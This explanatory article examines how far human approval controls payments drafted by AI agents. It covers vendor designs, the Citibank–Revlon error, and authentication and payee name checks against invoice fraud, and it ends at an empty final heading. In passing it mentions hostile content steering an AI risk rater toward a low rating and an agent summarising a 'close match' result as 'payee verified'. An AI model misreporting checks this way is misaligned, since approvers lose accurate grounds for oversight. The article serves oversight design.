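# Meaningful human control over payments and other actions prepared by AI agents

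## How an agent prepares a payment and what the approver decides

Meaningful human control over an automated action means that a person decides whether the action goes ahead and does more than press the last button. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have competing theories of what more is required. The question now arises in ordinary office finance because AI agents read invoices, look up suppliers and draft payments. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out a task in several steps and operate other software. Vendors generally require a person's consent before money moves, at least by default. How much control that consent provides depends on what the person knew and did before giving it.

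In an invented example, a company receives an invoice for €48,200 from a supplier it has used for years, and the invoice matches the purchase order. But last week an email in the supplier's name announced a new bank account, and a clerk updated the supplier's record. The agent drafts a payment to the new account and writes "matches purchase order, approved supplier" above the approval button. One approver reads this line and approves the payment. Another checks the account number against the old record, sees that it has changed, and phones the supplier on a number that was on file before the email came.

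If the supplier really has changed banks, both approvers release the same payment, and the system log holds the same entry for each: a name, a time and "approved". If the email came from a thief, which is a common fraud, the agent's line is still accurate, and only the telephone call stops the payment.

Payment preparation is all the work done before a payment is released: collecting documents; choosing the payee, amount, account and date; running checks; and drafting the order. The preparer, who does this work, may be a person or an agent. The approver is the person whose consent the payment needs.

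### From the invoice to the bank statement

Preparation begins when an invoice arrives, usually as a PDF attached to an email. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in the accounting program Business Central that watches a mailbox, picks up unread messages and uses optical character recognition to extract the supplier's name, the amounts and the line items. By then the agent has already decided which files count as invoices, and it skips any email with more than ten attachments. The agents of Ramp, an expense-management company, drop duplicates and messages that fall outside the customer's intake policy, and send notices explaining each omission. The approver can normally open the PDF and check the amount, but she cannot see items that never entered her queue. These include the email about the new account, which was not an invoice and which somebody else had received and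 acted on a week earlier.

The agent next compares the invoice with the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy and at what price, and with the delivery record, which shows what arrived. Accountants call this three-way matching. The agent has discretion when the documents almost match, since the stronger systems, according to Ramp, also handle partial deliveries and slight price differences. The approver usually sees the result, "matched", and can open the documents in a click or two. She could repeat the comparison in a few minutes, but for the €48,200 invoice that would waste her time, because the match is correct and a purchase order sets the goods and price but rarely specifies where the money goes.

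The example depends on how the agent chooses the payee and account. An agent has to work out which supplier in the company's files sent the invoice. Microsoft's agent tries official identifiers such as VAT registration numbers, then similar names and addresses, then an AI search through the supplier list and past transactions. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* warns that the matches can be inaccurate. But an agent can pick the right supplier and still pay the wrong person, because it takes the account number from the supplier's record. The approver sees a familiar name and perhaps an account number that means nothing to her. She learns that the number is new only if the software shows the record's history or she looks for it. To redo this step, she would compare the number with an earlier payment and make a phone call. That might take ten minutes, and she can hardly delegate it to the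 agent that relied on the record.

When Microsoft's agent adds a supplier, the new record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve suppliers and their bank accounts by calling back the supplier's finance department, often because they must do so to pass an audit. But the automatic block applies only to new records, so a long-standing supplier whose account number changed a week ago would not trigger it.

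Duplicate and limit checks come next. The agent looks for an earlier bill with the same number or amount and for anything unusual about this one. Ramp's announcement of its accounts payable agents, *AP just became autonomous*, claims that they use more than 60 fraud signals. The approver sees any warnings but hardly ever the checks that found no problem, though she could search the ledger for a duplicate in a minute. Limits depend on the amount. In the accounting program Sage Intacct, a payment request goes to people with the approval level for its size, as *Approve or decline a bill payment request* explains. A misread decimal point at intake, such as €4,820 for €48,200, can therefore change who reviews the payment. The invoice in the example correctly passes all these checks because the company owes the money and the bill is not a duplicate.

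The agent enters the results in the draft's fields: payee, bank account, amount, payment date, and the ledger accounts that the cost belongs to. Ramp claims, based on internal data from September 2025, that its agents get 85% of accounting fields right the first time. Someone can correct a wrong ledger account the next month, but a payment to the wrong bank account may be impossible to reverse. The approver can compare every field with the PDF. Many invoices include the supplier's bank details, so this comparison might already expose the change, unless the thief also sent the invoice.

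The agent then writes the summary, and its choices here are the hardest to check. Ramp's agents condense the supplier's history, contract terms, coding and earlier bills, and recommend either approval or further review. The summary doesn't show the approver what the agent left out, which in the example was the fact she most needed. She can check the summary only by going back to the documents.

The agent makes no decisions at the approval step. The approver can accept or decline, and Sage Intacct lets her add a comment with her reasons. Software then releases the payment by sending the order to the bank or, in one Ramp variant, by creating a virtual card for the exact amount and entering its details in the supplier's payment portal on the due date. After release, she can no longer change her decision and can only try to get the money back. The last step, reconciliation, matches the cleared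 transaction to the bill, and Ramp also automates this for its card payments. Reconciliation would not reveal the theft of €48,200, because the payment would match an open bill for that amount. The company would learn of the theft when the real supplier asked for its money.

Consumers go through a shorter process. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, gives the example of a user who asks for a holiday in Argentina below a set price and wants to pay with the most rewarding card in the wallet. The agent searches, watches prices, fills the basket and picks the card. In some models, it then asks the customer to check and confirm. In others, the customer funds an "AI wallet" in advance and the agent spends up to the cap without asking. A customer who is asked to confirm sees the item, the price and the card. Unlike an accounts department, she knows what she wanted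 without consulting a purchase order. But she has no second record or colleague to consult, and the screen no longer shows the hotels the agent passed over. To redo that choice, she would have to repeat the search she had delegated to the agent.

### Formal and substantive approval

A formal approval completes the required step, whether or not the approver assessed the payment. A substantive approval rests on the approver's own assessment, which could have led them to reject the payment. Both approvers of the €48,200 payment completed the step, but only the one who telephoned gave a substantive approval.

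Auditors have long had to deal with this difference, because a signature is the easiest thing for a company to show them. The staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, wrote in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that proof of a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. The staff were discussing managers' reviews of figures, such as a monthly comparison of results with the budget, rather than the release of single payments, but their advice applies easily to payments too. They told auditors to examine what information the reviewer used, how large a discrepancy has to be before she investigates it, what she then does, and whether she has the competence and authority. They also repeated a caution from the auditing standard that auditors cannot infer that a control works from finding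 no errors in the accounts. A finance department that has never paid a false account may have good approvers, or nobody may have tried to defraud it yet.

An approval can be substantive without the approver repeating all the work. The approver who telephoned accepted what the agent reported about the purchase order and did not open the delivery record. She checked the point where a mistake was both plausible and expensive. If approvers had to repeat every step, the agent would save no one any time.

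The approver also does not have to disagree with the agent. If she phones the supplier and it confirms the new account, her approval is as substantive as a refusal would have been, because she would have stopped the payment had the supplier answered differently. An approver who rejects every tenth payment to look diligent disagrees with the agent fairly often but does not assess any of the payments.

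Acceptance rates are weak evidence of how carefully approvers check payments. Ramp reports that its agents issued 90,000 approval recommendations, with a 90% acceptance rate. If nearly all the bills were sound, that rate could come from careful approvers or from approvers who approve anything without an obvious error. The catch rate, the share of faulty payments that approvers stop, would be a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing which payments were faulty.

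Suppose an approver considers whether the company should spend €48,200 with this supplier, then approves the payment without checking the bank account. Her approval is substantive for the purchase, but for the bank account it is as empty as a quick click. So it makes little sense to call an approval substantive without saying which errors it could have stopped.

### Evidence that the agent did not select

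If everything on the approver's screen came from the agent, she can read all of it carefully and still have only the agent's judgement to rely on. The agent can shape her decision without recommending anything, because it selects the evidence. If it shows the purchase order but leaves out a change to the payee's account, it has largely determined what a reasonable reader will conclude.

Independent evidence is information about the payment that reaches the approver without the preparer writing or selecting it. Examples are the old account number and the supplier's answer by telephone, provided that the phone number came from the old file. A phone number copied from last week's email would connect the approver with whoever sent the email.

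One popular remedy is to show approvers more information. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action. It advises developers to also show the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences. This should help reviewers catch many errors. For example, a reviewer who sees that the agent relied on a week-old record may question that record. But the agent writes the reasoning itself, so the reasoning does not give the reviewer a second source. AWS also advises that software that sorts requests by risk must not rely on a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, because hostile content could push the model towards a low rating. Hostile content could similarly mislead an approver who reads only what such a model selected.

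Companies can still give their auditors electronic documents that came from outside the company, such as purchase orders or records of cash received. But a stricter audit rule, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, requires the auditor to find out where the documents came from and how the company handled them. The auditor then has to test whether the company modified them, or test the company's controls over them. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) discusses this requirement.

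PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) shows how modest such a test can be. In one example, the auditor compares a selection of customer payments from the company's automated bank feed with the bank statements. In another, she compares the company's file of tax rates with the rates on the tax authorities' websites. For a large number of small, low-risk invoices from many unrelated suppliers, the staff ask for no separate test, as long as there is no more than a remote possibility that somebody altered them in a way that matters. The bank statements also reach the auditor through the company, so she can rely on them only because she has already evaluated their reliability elsewhere in the audit.

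The parallel with payments isn't exact. A company may want to mislead its auditor, whereas a payables agent has no stake in where €48,200 ends up. But an agent that works from a stale record or a forged document can still mislead the approver, because it will pass the error on in a properly prepared payment request.

### Maker-checker when the maker is software

Banks used the maker-checker rule, also called the four-eyes principle, long before there were AI agents. It requires one person to enter a transaction and another to confirm it. A clerk then needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and a mistake gets through only if both people miss it. The rule works because the two people know different things about the company and its suppliers.

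When an agent is the maker, it replaces one of the two people the maker-checker rule requires. Microsoft's agent works under its own user identity, so the record can still appear to comply, with different names for maker and checker. But no person drafted the payment, so nobody at that stage could remember, for example, that the supplier's bookkeeper always phones before changing anything. Microsoft concedes that its system cannot understand business context or evaluate accuracy as people can.

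The approver may be the same person who asked the agent to prepare the payment. Mercury, a financial-technology company that offers business accounts, lets customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside services. If a customer's policies would let a payment through without approval, Mercury requires the requester to approve it. This is a sensible safeguard against an assistant misunderstanding its user, but it doesn't add a second person who could catch the user's own mistake or a deceptive invoice that both the user and the assistant accepted.

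Volume also changes the checker's job. A human maker works at roughly the checker's speed, but an agent can work much faster. Microsoft caps its agent at 500 invoices a day. A single approver reviewing that many in an eight-hour day without breaks would have less than a minute for each. That estimate doesn't account for approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as similar requests pile up.

Software has advantages as a maker. It can run the same duplicate search on the last invoice of the day as on the first, it has no personal ties to suppliers, and Microsoft's version records a timeline of every step it took, which few clerks do. These advantages improve the preparation and can make faulty payments rarer, but they do not help the approver recognise one. Ramp's agents both code the bill and advise the approver on whether to accept it, so the approver starts from the maker's opinion of its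 own work.

### What current products leave to the approver

Among current products, Microsoft's agent prepares a draft that a person finalises to create a purchase invoice. The company still has to approve, post and pay that invoice. Microsoft therefore claims that the agent "never performs severe or irreversible actions". The claim is plausible for what the agent itself does, but a mistake in a draft becomes irreversible once enough people have approved it without checking it. Microsoft also says the agent does not support purchase order matching, approval flows or anomaly detection, so a company that wants those checks has to get them from other software or from its staff.

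The human steps in Microsoft's flow aren't fixed either. According to the FAQ, converting a draft into a purchase invoice is a high-risk action that requires human approval. According to the overview, the supervisor's review of the suggested details depends on the settings and the agent's confidence, and Microsoft intends to make some compulsory steps optional in time. The screen shows the supervisor how many fields to review, and a tip on each field gives the agent's reasoning. Microsoft presents these tips as a way to gain trust in the agent's work. The approver of the €48,200 would have found a reason to distrust one particular field more useful.

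In Mercury, an AI tool can request a payment to an existing recipient but cannot approve it. The directory entry for the Claude version, Anthropic's *Mercury*, lists tools with names such as "requestSendMoney" and includes a request that users review outputs before acting. The restriction to existing recipients keeps the tool from requesting a payment to a newly invented supplier, though it would still allow a request to pay the supplier in the example. Employees' reimbursements are an exception. If the user has the right to approve them, the AI tool can approve one as well, and Mercury pays it with no separate approval step.

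Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, the documentation for the payment company's business accounts, describes one tool that lets an agent set up a recipient and another that lets it send money. By default, a person must review and approve any action that results in live money movement. Setting up a recipient moves no money, so the default, read literally, allows a new account number to enter the system without review. The approver may first see that number when asked to approve a payment to it.

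Meow, which sells banking services to businesses, markets the division of labour between agent and approver as a product. Its *What business finance tools let an AI agent prepare payments* describes separate initiators and approvers for wires, transfers, cheques and cards, with a "request-to-spend" tier for agents. Prepared payments wait in a queue where the account holder can reject them individually, and, according to Meow's *How the Request-to-Spend Model Works*, the agent's access key prevents it from executing them. If the vendor's claims about its own system are true, a person must click to approve a payment. Meow's *Spend Management in the Age of AI Agents* adds that the AI model never sees account numbers. This keeps the numbers from leaking but also prevents the model from detecting when one changes, so other software or the approver must check for changes.

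Some vendors advertise how little people have to do. SAP's *Autonomous Spend* promises an assistant that extracts invoice data, looks for fraud and anomalies, routes invoices for approval and posts them for payment, all "with minimal human input". Ramp assures customers that creating a bill automatically does not bypass any approver. However, *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that Ramp's platform can process, approve and pay an invoice in as few as three clicks, and the company's own announcement approvingly describes how decision-makers "skim" and move on. The formal approval step remains, but approvers have less time to make it a substantive review.

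The barest version is a feature of Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS toolkit. It pauses the agent and passes on the name and parameter values of the function the agent would run, for a yes or a no. For the €48,200, this might be "send payment", a sum and an account number. That could serve a careful approver better than the friendly summary, since she would see the account number.

Some systems also let the customer stop approving each action. AWS describes standing grants, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that fit the pattern go ahead without asking. It advises developers to keep these grants narrow and to exclude higher-risk operations or have people reconfirm them at intervals. Meow recommends starting with request-to-spend and lets customers switch to full autonomy, within spending controls, once they have gained confidence in the agent's behaviour.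 If the approvers clicked without checking, several months of approved payments will look like good grounds for that confidence even though nobody tested the agent.

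## Citibank's mistaken payment of 2020 and its three approvals

An approval can fail even when the people giving it are not careless. On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank handled the same payment, and each concluded that about $7.8 million of interest would go to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company. The bank sent the interest plus $893,944,008.52 of its own money. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan tried the resulting lawsuit that December, and his findings describe almost minute by minute what each of the three did and believed. The Second Circuit's opinion on appeal, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), repeats those findings nearly word for word.

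### Why the bank entered a repayment it did not intend to make

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to Revlon in 2016, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Revlon did not have to repay the principal until 2023. In August 2020, five of the lenders, all under one manager, were exchanging their shares of this loan for shares of a newer one. In such an exchange, the borrower pays the accrued interest but no principal, because the lender receives a new note instead. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay all the lenders their accrued interest on the day of the exchange, and Citibank received the money for this at 4:54 p.m.

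Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to record this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Flexcube would then pay interest to every lender. It would also pay out the principal unless staff diverted it to a "wash account", an internal account for entries in which no cash leaves the bank. Afterwards they could rebuild the loan in the system without the five departing lenders. The records would show a repayment of $894 million, but that money would have stayed at Citibank.

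This was risky because Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless an employee overrode the default. The default existed because the vast majority of the wire payments Citibank processed in Flexcube went to third parties. The override menu had several boxes, each with a field for an account number. According to Citibank's manual, an employee who wanted to keep principal inside the bank had to tick FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL and enter the wash account in all three fields. The three people who handled the payment all believed that PRINCIPAL alone was enough.

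The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the screenshot in Furman's judgment shows that the user clearly directed PRINCIPAL to an internal ledger account, with an instruction to overwrite the default. The firm calls the other two fields "cryptic additions". The mistake is easy to understand, because somebody checking what would happen to the principal would look for the word "principal" and find it next to the correct account.

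### What the maker, the checker and the approver each saw

Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, which adds a third person to the maker-checker rule. The maker entered the payment, the checker verified it, and an approver reviewed the work of both. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a company based in India, and handled only Citibank matters. The approver, Vincent Fratta, was a Citibank senior manager in Delaware. Citibank gave only him that title, although the payment also needed the checker's consent.

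The maker built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. and ticked only the PRINCIPAL box. He then emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to a deposit account. The checker reviewed the entry, agreed, and wrote to Fratta, "Principal set to Wash". Fratta answered, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

The checker's note described a setting, but Fratta went further in his reply and predicted where the money would go. All three men misunderstood how the setting would affect the payment. Their emails expressed the same belief about Flexcube, which none of them had tested, so their agreement did not confirm it.

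If the maker had forgotten to tick PRINCIPAL, the checker or Fratta might well have noticed, and either could have stopped the payment. Their approvals may therefore have been substantive for that mistake, but they were only formal for the missing FRONT and FUND entries. Closer attention to the screen would not have changed this, because the screen looked just as the reviewers thought a correct one should. Only about a quarter of an hour passed between the maker's email and the checker's confirmation that the payment had gone. A full hour would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the manual, which people seldom do when they are sure they know what it says.

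As the checker took the final steps, Flexcube displayed a warning, which the court calls a "stop sign", that funds would leave the bank, and he had to choose whether to continue. The warning did not give the amount or indicate whether the funds were interest, principal or both. He intended funds to leave the bank, since the lenders were supposed to get their interest, and he clicked "YES".

A warning is informative only if it is more likely to appear when something is wrong than when nothing is. This one would presumably have appeared even if the maker had filled in all three fields, because the interest would still have gone out by wire. If the checker had put the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand before seeing the warning, he would have had no reason to change that estimate afterwards.

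Adding an amount to the warning might not have been enough either. At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent the checker the supporting documents, including screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because he assumed the larger figure was the transfer to the wash account, where he expected exactly that amount. A useful warning would have had to show that $901.7 million was about to leave the bank, a total inconsistent with the principal staying inside.

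### The comparison that exposed the error

Around nine the next morning, the checker began his routine reconciliation, comparing the previous day's credits and debits to find "cash breaks", where they did not match. He quickly found some very large ones. At 9:37 he wrote to Fratta that the principal had been set to wash but the funds seemed to have gone out, and asked whether to report this to technical support.

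One of the men who had approved the payment also caught the mistake, though he still thought the settings for FRONT and FUND were right. Fratta thought so too, and warned his team that Flexcube was not working properly. The maker sent technical support his screenshots to show that he had chosen the correct options. Fratta learned later that day that the software had followed their instructions. He testified that he came to see himself as "one of the humans responsible for the error", according to Banking Dive, a trade publication that covered the trial.

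The false belief lasted for hours after the money had gone, but someone looking at the cash could still see the loss. To find the error, the checker needed a record of where the money had gone, rather than better training, because the record did not depend on his understanding of the menu.

A similar comparison before release would have prevented the loss. Revlon had sent about $7.8 million for the interest, and Citibank was about to send out roughly 115 times as much. A bank that passes on a borrower's payments should not normally pay out more than it has received, so anyone who compared the two amounts would have seen that something was badly wrong, even without knowing what any of the boxes did.

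The receipt from Revlon is independent evidence because the maker neither wrote nor selected it. The outgoing total must be equally independent, so it has to come from the wires that the software is about to send. A reviewer who worked it out from the maker's email would have got $7.8 million, which matched the receipt exactly. Software could also compare the two figures and hold any payment that exceeds the money received. This would cause some false alarms, for example if a bank chose to advance money to lenders, but somebody could explain those before release.

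Citibank's notices to the lenders were another record of what it meant to pay. The team sent them at about 5:30 p.m., stating how much interest each lender would receive and not mentioning principal. Comparing their total with the wires would also have shown the mismatch. The notices were a less independent check than Revlon's payment, because the same team had produced them, but they did not depend on the override menu. Early on 12 August, after the money had left, a fund administrator wrote to HPS, an investment firm that managed some of the lenders' holdings, surprised by a full repayment that Citibank's notice did not indicate.

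Comparing money in with money out detects a wrong amount but does little against a wrong account, like the one in the €48,200 example.

In April 2024, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), summarising a Financial Times report, writes that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with account balances 90 minutes after the posting. According to Fortune, no money left the bank, and staff reversed the entry several hours later. The first two employees may not have been paying attention, so the incident is poor evidence of a shared belief. It is still a second example of staff finding an error through account balances after two reviews of the transaction had missed it.

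### Who kept the money

Managers for about two hundred of the lenders returned some $385 million when Citibank asked. Ten others, whose clients held about $500 million, refused. On 16 February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep the money. New York law sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. The law firm Cadwalader explains that Furman thought the lenders could reasonably believe the repayment was intentional, partly because each had received exactly what Revlon owed it. If the sums had been slightly off, the lenders would have had more reason to suspect a typing error.

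Flexcube had correctly calculated a repayment that nobody wanted, so approvers who checked those exact sums against the loan would have found no error.

The Second Circuit vacated the judgment on 8 September 2022, holding that the debt was not yet due and that the lenders had notice of the mistake. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the judges relied on several warning signs: Revlon was insolvent, its loan traded at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and nobody had sent the required notice of early repayment. Four days before the payment, Revlon had also offered to exchange other debt, which made little sense if it could repay this loan in full. The judges thought the managers should at least have phoned Citibank because of these signs, but none of the ten had. The remaining lenders settled that December, more than two years after the transfer, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi,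 Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022).

### How a shared belief defeats three reviews

Six-eye review looks extremely safe if one assumes that the three reviewers fail independently, meaning that one reviewer's miss makes the others no more likely to miss the same fault. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faulty payments, a figure chosen for illustration and not an estimate for Citibank. The chance that all three miss a given fault is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

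Now add a 5% chance that all three share a false belief about the system, which makes the fault invisible to them. If they share it, they all miss the fault. In the other 95% of cases they work as before. The joint miss rate is then:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

That is about fifty times the first result, and nearly all of it comes from the shared belief. The same sum for other numbers of reviewers shows how little the later ones contribute:

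| Reviewers | Faults missed if reviewers fail independently | Faults missed with a 5% chance of a shared false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

The second reviewer is well worth having because she catches most of the first one's ordinary slips. The third lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point, and the fourth by less than a tenth of a point. Adding more reviewers who hold the same belief and see the same screen cannot bring the rate below 5%.

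Suppose that instead of adding a fourth such reviewer, the bank assigns someone to compare the money going out with the money received. She also misses 10% of faults, but the false belief about the menu does not affect her work, so the miss rate falls from 5.1% to about 0.5%. She is no more diligent than her colleagues, but she helps much more because she checks something different.

Including the shared belief raised each reviewer's miss rate in the example from 10% to 14.5%, but this increase hardly affects the result. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults overall, with the shared belief already included, three of them together still miss about 5%. A bank that tested its reviewers one at a time would measure 10% for each, multiply the rates, and expect all three to miss one fault in a thousand, when the true figure was about one in twenty. Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents can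 make the same mistake, and some refuse to use a probability below a fixed minimum for a series of human errors, whatever the multiplication gives.

The model is crude. A false belief may only partly keep some reviewers from noticing an error, and one of them might have a doubt and ask, which would lower the miss rate. But people may check less carefully when they know a colleague will check too, and only experiments can show how much less.

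The 5% also applies to the team rather than to each payment. A team that has the false belief will mishandle every payment that depends on it until somebody finds out. Years of successful ordinary wires would not reveal the problem, because those wires don't require the override. Citibank's staff presumably seldom needed it, since so many of their payments were meant to leave the bank.

### From six eyes to an AI agent

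No AI was involved in the Revlon payment. A person filled in the menu, and the three people who reviewed the transfer were trained and had the authority to stop it. The case therefore can't show whether people defer to an agent's recommendation, or how their scrutiny changes over hundreds of requests. It is also a single failure, famous because of its size, and doesn't show how many errors the same procedure had caught before.

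In some ways these reviewers were better placed than many people who approve an agent's payments. They used the payment software in their jobs and had a manual that contained the right answer, whereas an approver in an accounts department may never have entered a payment in the system the agent uses. The Citibank reviewers already held their false belief when the emails arrived. An approver could get one from reading the agent's summary, and would then also be unlikely to catch the mistake.

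Automation might well have prevented this mistake. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate. Software that follows the manual would fill in all three fields every time. But an agent that is wrong about how a payment system behaves can repeat the error in every payment of that kind. A second agent checking the first may make the same error if it runs on the same model or reads the same records.

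Suppose the company with the €48,200 invoice reacts to a fraud scare by requiring three approvers for large payments. If all three read "matches purchase order, approved supplier" and look up the account in the updated supplier record, the company has tripled the work and still nobody has checked the change of account. A better approach would be to keep two approvers and give the second one the account number from the last payment that the supplier confirmed receiving.

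## Bank authentication and customers deceived into approving

The warning that Citibank's checker clicked through did not state an amount. In the EU and the UK, by contrast, the law generally requires a bank to show a customer making an electronic payment how much will go to whom, and it requires the bank to verify that the person approving is the customer. These requirements, known as strong customer authentication, work well against a thief who has stolen a password but offer little protection to a customer whom a thief has deceived into approving a payment.

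### What strong customer authentication proves

The bank must check at least two independent elements from three categories, which Freshfields lists as knowledge, possession and inherence. A PIN is something the customer knows, a phone is something she has, and a fingerprint is part of her. The elements must be independent so that a thief who obtains one does not also get the other.

A further rule, dynamic linking, ties the check to one particular payment. Article 5 of the EU's technical standards, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The bank must also generate an authentication code specific to both, and the code it accepts has to correspond to the original details. The UK has the same rule, in almost the same words, in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and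 Common and Secure Methods of Communication*. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, supervises payment firms there.)

Suppose the approver of the €48,200 invoice releases the payment through her bank's app. The app shows her the sum and the payee, she confirms with her fingerprint, and the app produces a code for that payment alone. If malicious software then changes the payee, the code no longer matches and the bank should refuse the payment. A thief who intercepts the code cannot use it for a different payment either.

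A successful authentication is good evidence that whoever held the two authentication elements formally approved this amount for this payee, but it is not evidence that the company owed the money, that the purchase was wise, or that the request came from the supplier. The bank has no purchase order and doesn't ask for one.

A bank must also infer who approved a payment. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking association, criminals talk customers into giving away one-time passcodes, then use them to make purchases or load stolen cards into digital wallets. UK Finance still credits passcodes, and authentication generally, with reducing the average loss from online fraud using stolen card details, which is now £132, compared with £300 a decade ago. But the number of these cases rose 13% in 2025, to almost 3.2 million.

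The rule also leaves some doubt about what it means to be aware of a payee. Companies often release payments in batches, and the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* records a question about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee in a batch. Its *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* records another, about whether part of the payee's identifier is enough for the code. Both are sensible questions for an engineer building a payment app, but an approver who saw the names of all forty suppliers in a batch would still be far from having assessed forty payments.

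### Customers who approve the right figures for a false reason

In authorised push payment fraud, a thief tricks somebody into sending him money by bank transfer. The victim enters the payment herself, sees the correct amount and payee, and passes authentication, so nothing in the bank's procedure has failed.

UK losses from payments that customers were deceived into approving rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, across 248,070 cases. In the first half of 2026 they reached £316 million, 22% more than in the same months of 2025, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026), a report on the association's half-year figures. Over the same period, losses to unauthorised fraud, where a thief makes the payment without the customer, fell 2% to £343.5 million, leaving the two totals nearly equal.

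UK Finance thinks these trends are connected because better authentication and fraud detection make accounts harder to break into, so criminals manipulate the account holders instead. That is plausible, but UK Finance represents the banks that paid for these defences, and cheap online advertising would also increase scams. Banks also told Open Banking (2026), which monitors UK payments that customers start through outside apps, that manipulation of customers remains the main driver of fraud in those payments.

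In business email compromise, a thief uses a hacked or imitated email account to get a company to pay him. The FBI puts US losses to this fraud at $3 billion for 2025, and most of the money went by wire transfer, CyberScoop (2026) reports.

UK Finance distinguishes two kinds of fraud that call for different checks. In what it calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine payee, such as her solicitor, and a thief diverts the money. A malicious payee, such as an online seller who vanishes or the promoter of a fake investment, receives the payment the victim intended to make and delivers nothing. Redirection accounted for over half of losses in 2020 but less than a quarter in 2025, while losses to malicious payees grew 35% in a year, to £437 million. An AI agent that searches for the cheapest holiday could well lead its user to a malicious payee. Checking the account number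 would not help her, because the account belongs to the seller she chose.

The €48,200 invoice is a case of redirection. UK Finance counts it under invoice and mandate scams, where the thief often intercepts emails or takes over an email account and claims that the bank details have changed. These scams cost £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest figure in UK Finance's series. Business accounts lost £28 million of that in 1,217 cases, or about £23,000 each. Businesses are attractive targets because they regularly make large payments, so a false one is hard to spot. They got back about 38% of their losses, compared with about 71% for personal accounts.

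### Why checking the invoice does not reveal a changed account

Suppose the thief has got into the supplier's mailbox, changed the bank details on the invoice, and announced the new details by email. An approver who carefully compares the payment with the invoice will find that they match, because both contain the thief's bank details.

| What the approver compares | Result when the account belongs to the thief |
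|---|---|
| Amount and goods with the purchase order | They match, because the debt is real |
| Account in the draft with the account on the invoice | They match, because the thief altered the invoice |
| Payee on the authentication screen with the draft | They match, because the bank shows what the draft contains |
| Account with the last payment the supplier confirmed | They differ |
| Payee's name with the name on the receiving account | They probably differ |
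| New details with what the supplier says on its old telephone number | The supplier denies the change |

None of the three matches checks the account number against anything the thief didn't control, even though three in a row look like strong confirmation. Dynamic linking even helps the thief here, because it protects the payment to him from tampering.

### Payee name checks

Banks traditionally routed transfers by account number alone, so a payment with a supplier's name on it could still go to a stranger's account. In a payee name check, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account number, and tells the payer the answer before she confirms. The answer is independent evidence because the receiving bank had no part in preparing the payment.

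Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer the check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, and those in other member states must do so by 9 July 2027, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

It is hard to say how much theft the name checks prevent. UK Finance writes only that they "may help" to catch redirected payments earlier. British losses to invoice and mandate scams fell by 40% between 2020 and 2025, and the number of cases halved, which is consistent with the checks working. But banks also improved their monitoring and warned their customers during those years, and UK Finance credits prevention and education in general. Cases fell by almost two-thirds on personal accounts but by one-third on business accounts, so even if name checks caused the whole decline, they have helped businesses less than individuals.

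A warning is also less effective if honest payments often trigger it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 payments go to recently changed accounts and 20 of those accounts belong to thieves. The check reports a mismatch for 18 of the 20, and for 5% of the honest payments, because some suppliers trade under a name that differs from the one on their account. That makes 18 true warnings and 499 false ones, so about one warning in 29 involves a thief. An approver who has dismissed a few dozen without harm will probably dismiss the next one too. If she phones the supplier after every warning, she has a chance to stop 18 of the 20 thefts with 517 calls, rather than the 10,000 she would need to check every payment.

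The two remaining thefts would pass the check with a clean result. A thief can get this result by changing the name as well as the number. If the thief's email says that a new billing company now collects the supplier's payments, and the agent copies both the company's name and its account number into the supplier's record, the two will match. The check compares the name with the number but does not verify that the name is the right one.

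The payment screen should show the approver the bank's own result from the payee name check, because an agent that receives "close match" might write "payee verified" in its summary.

### Calling the supplier back

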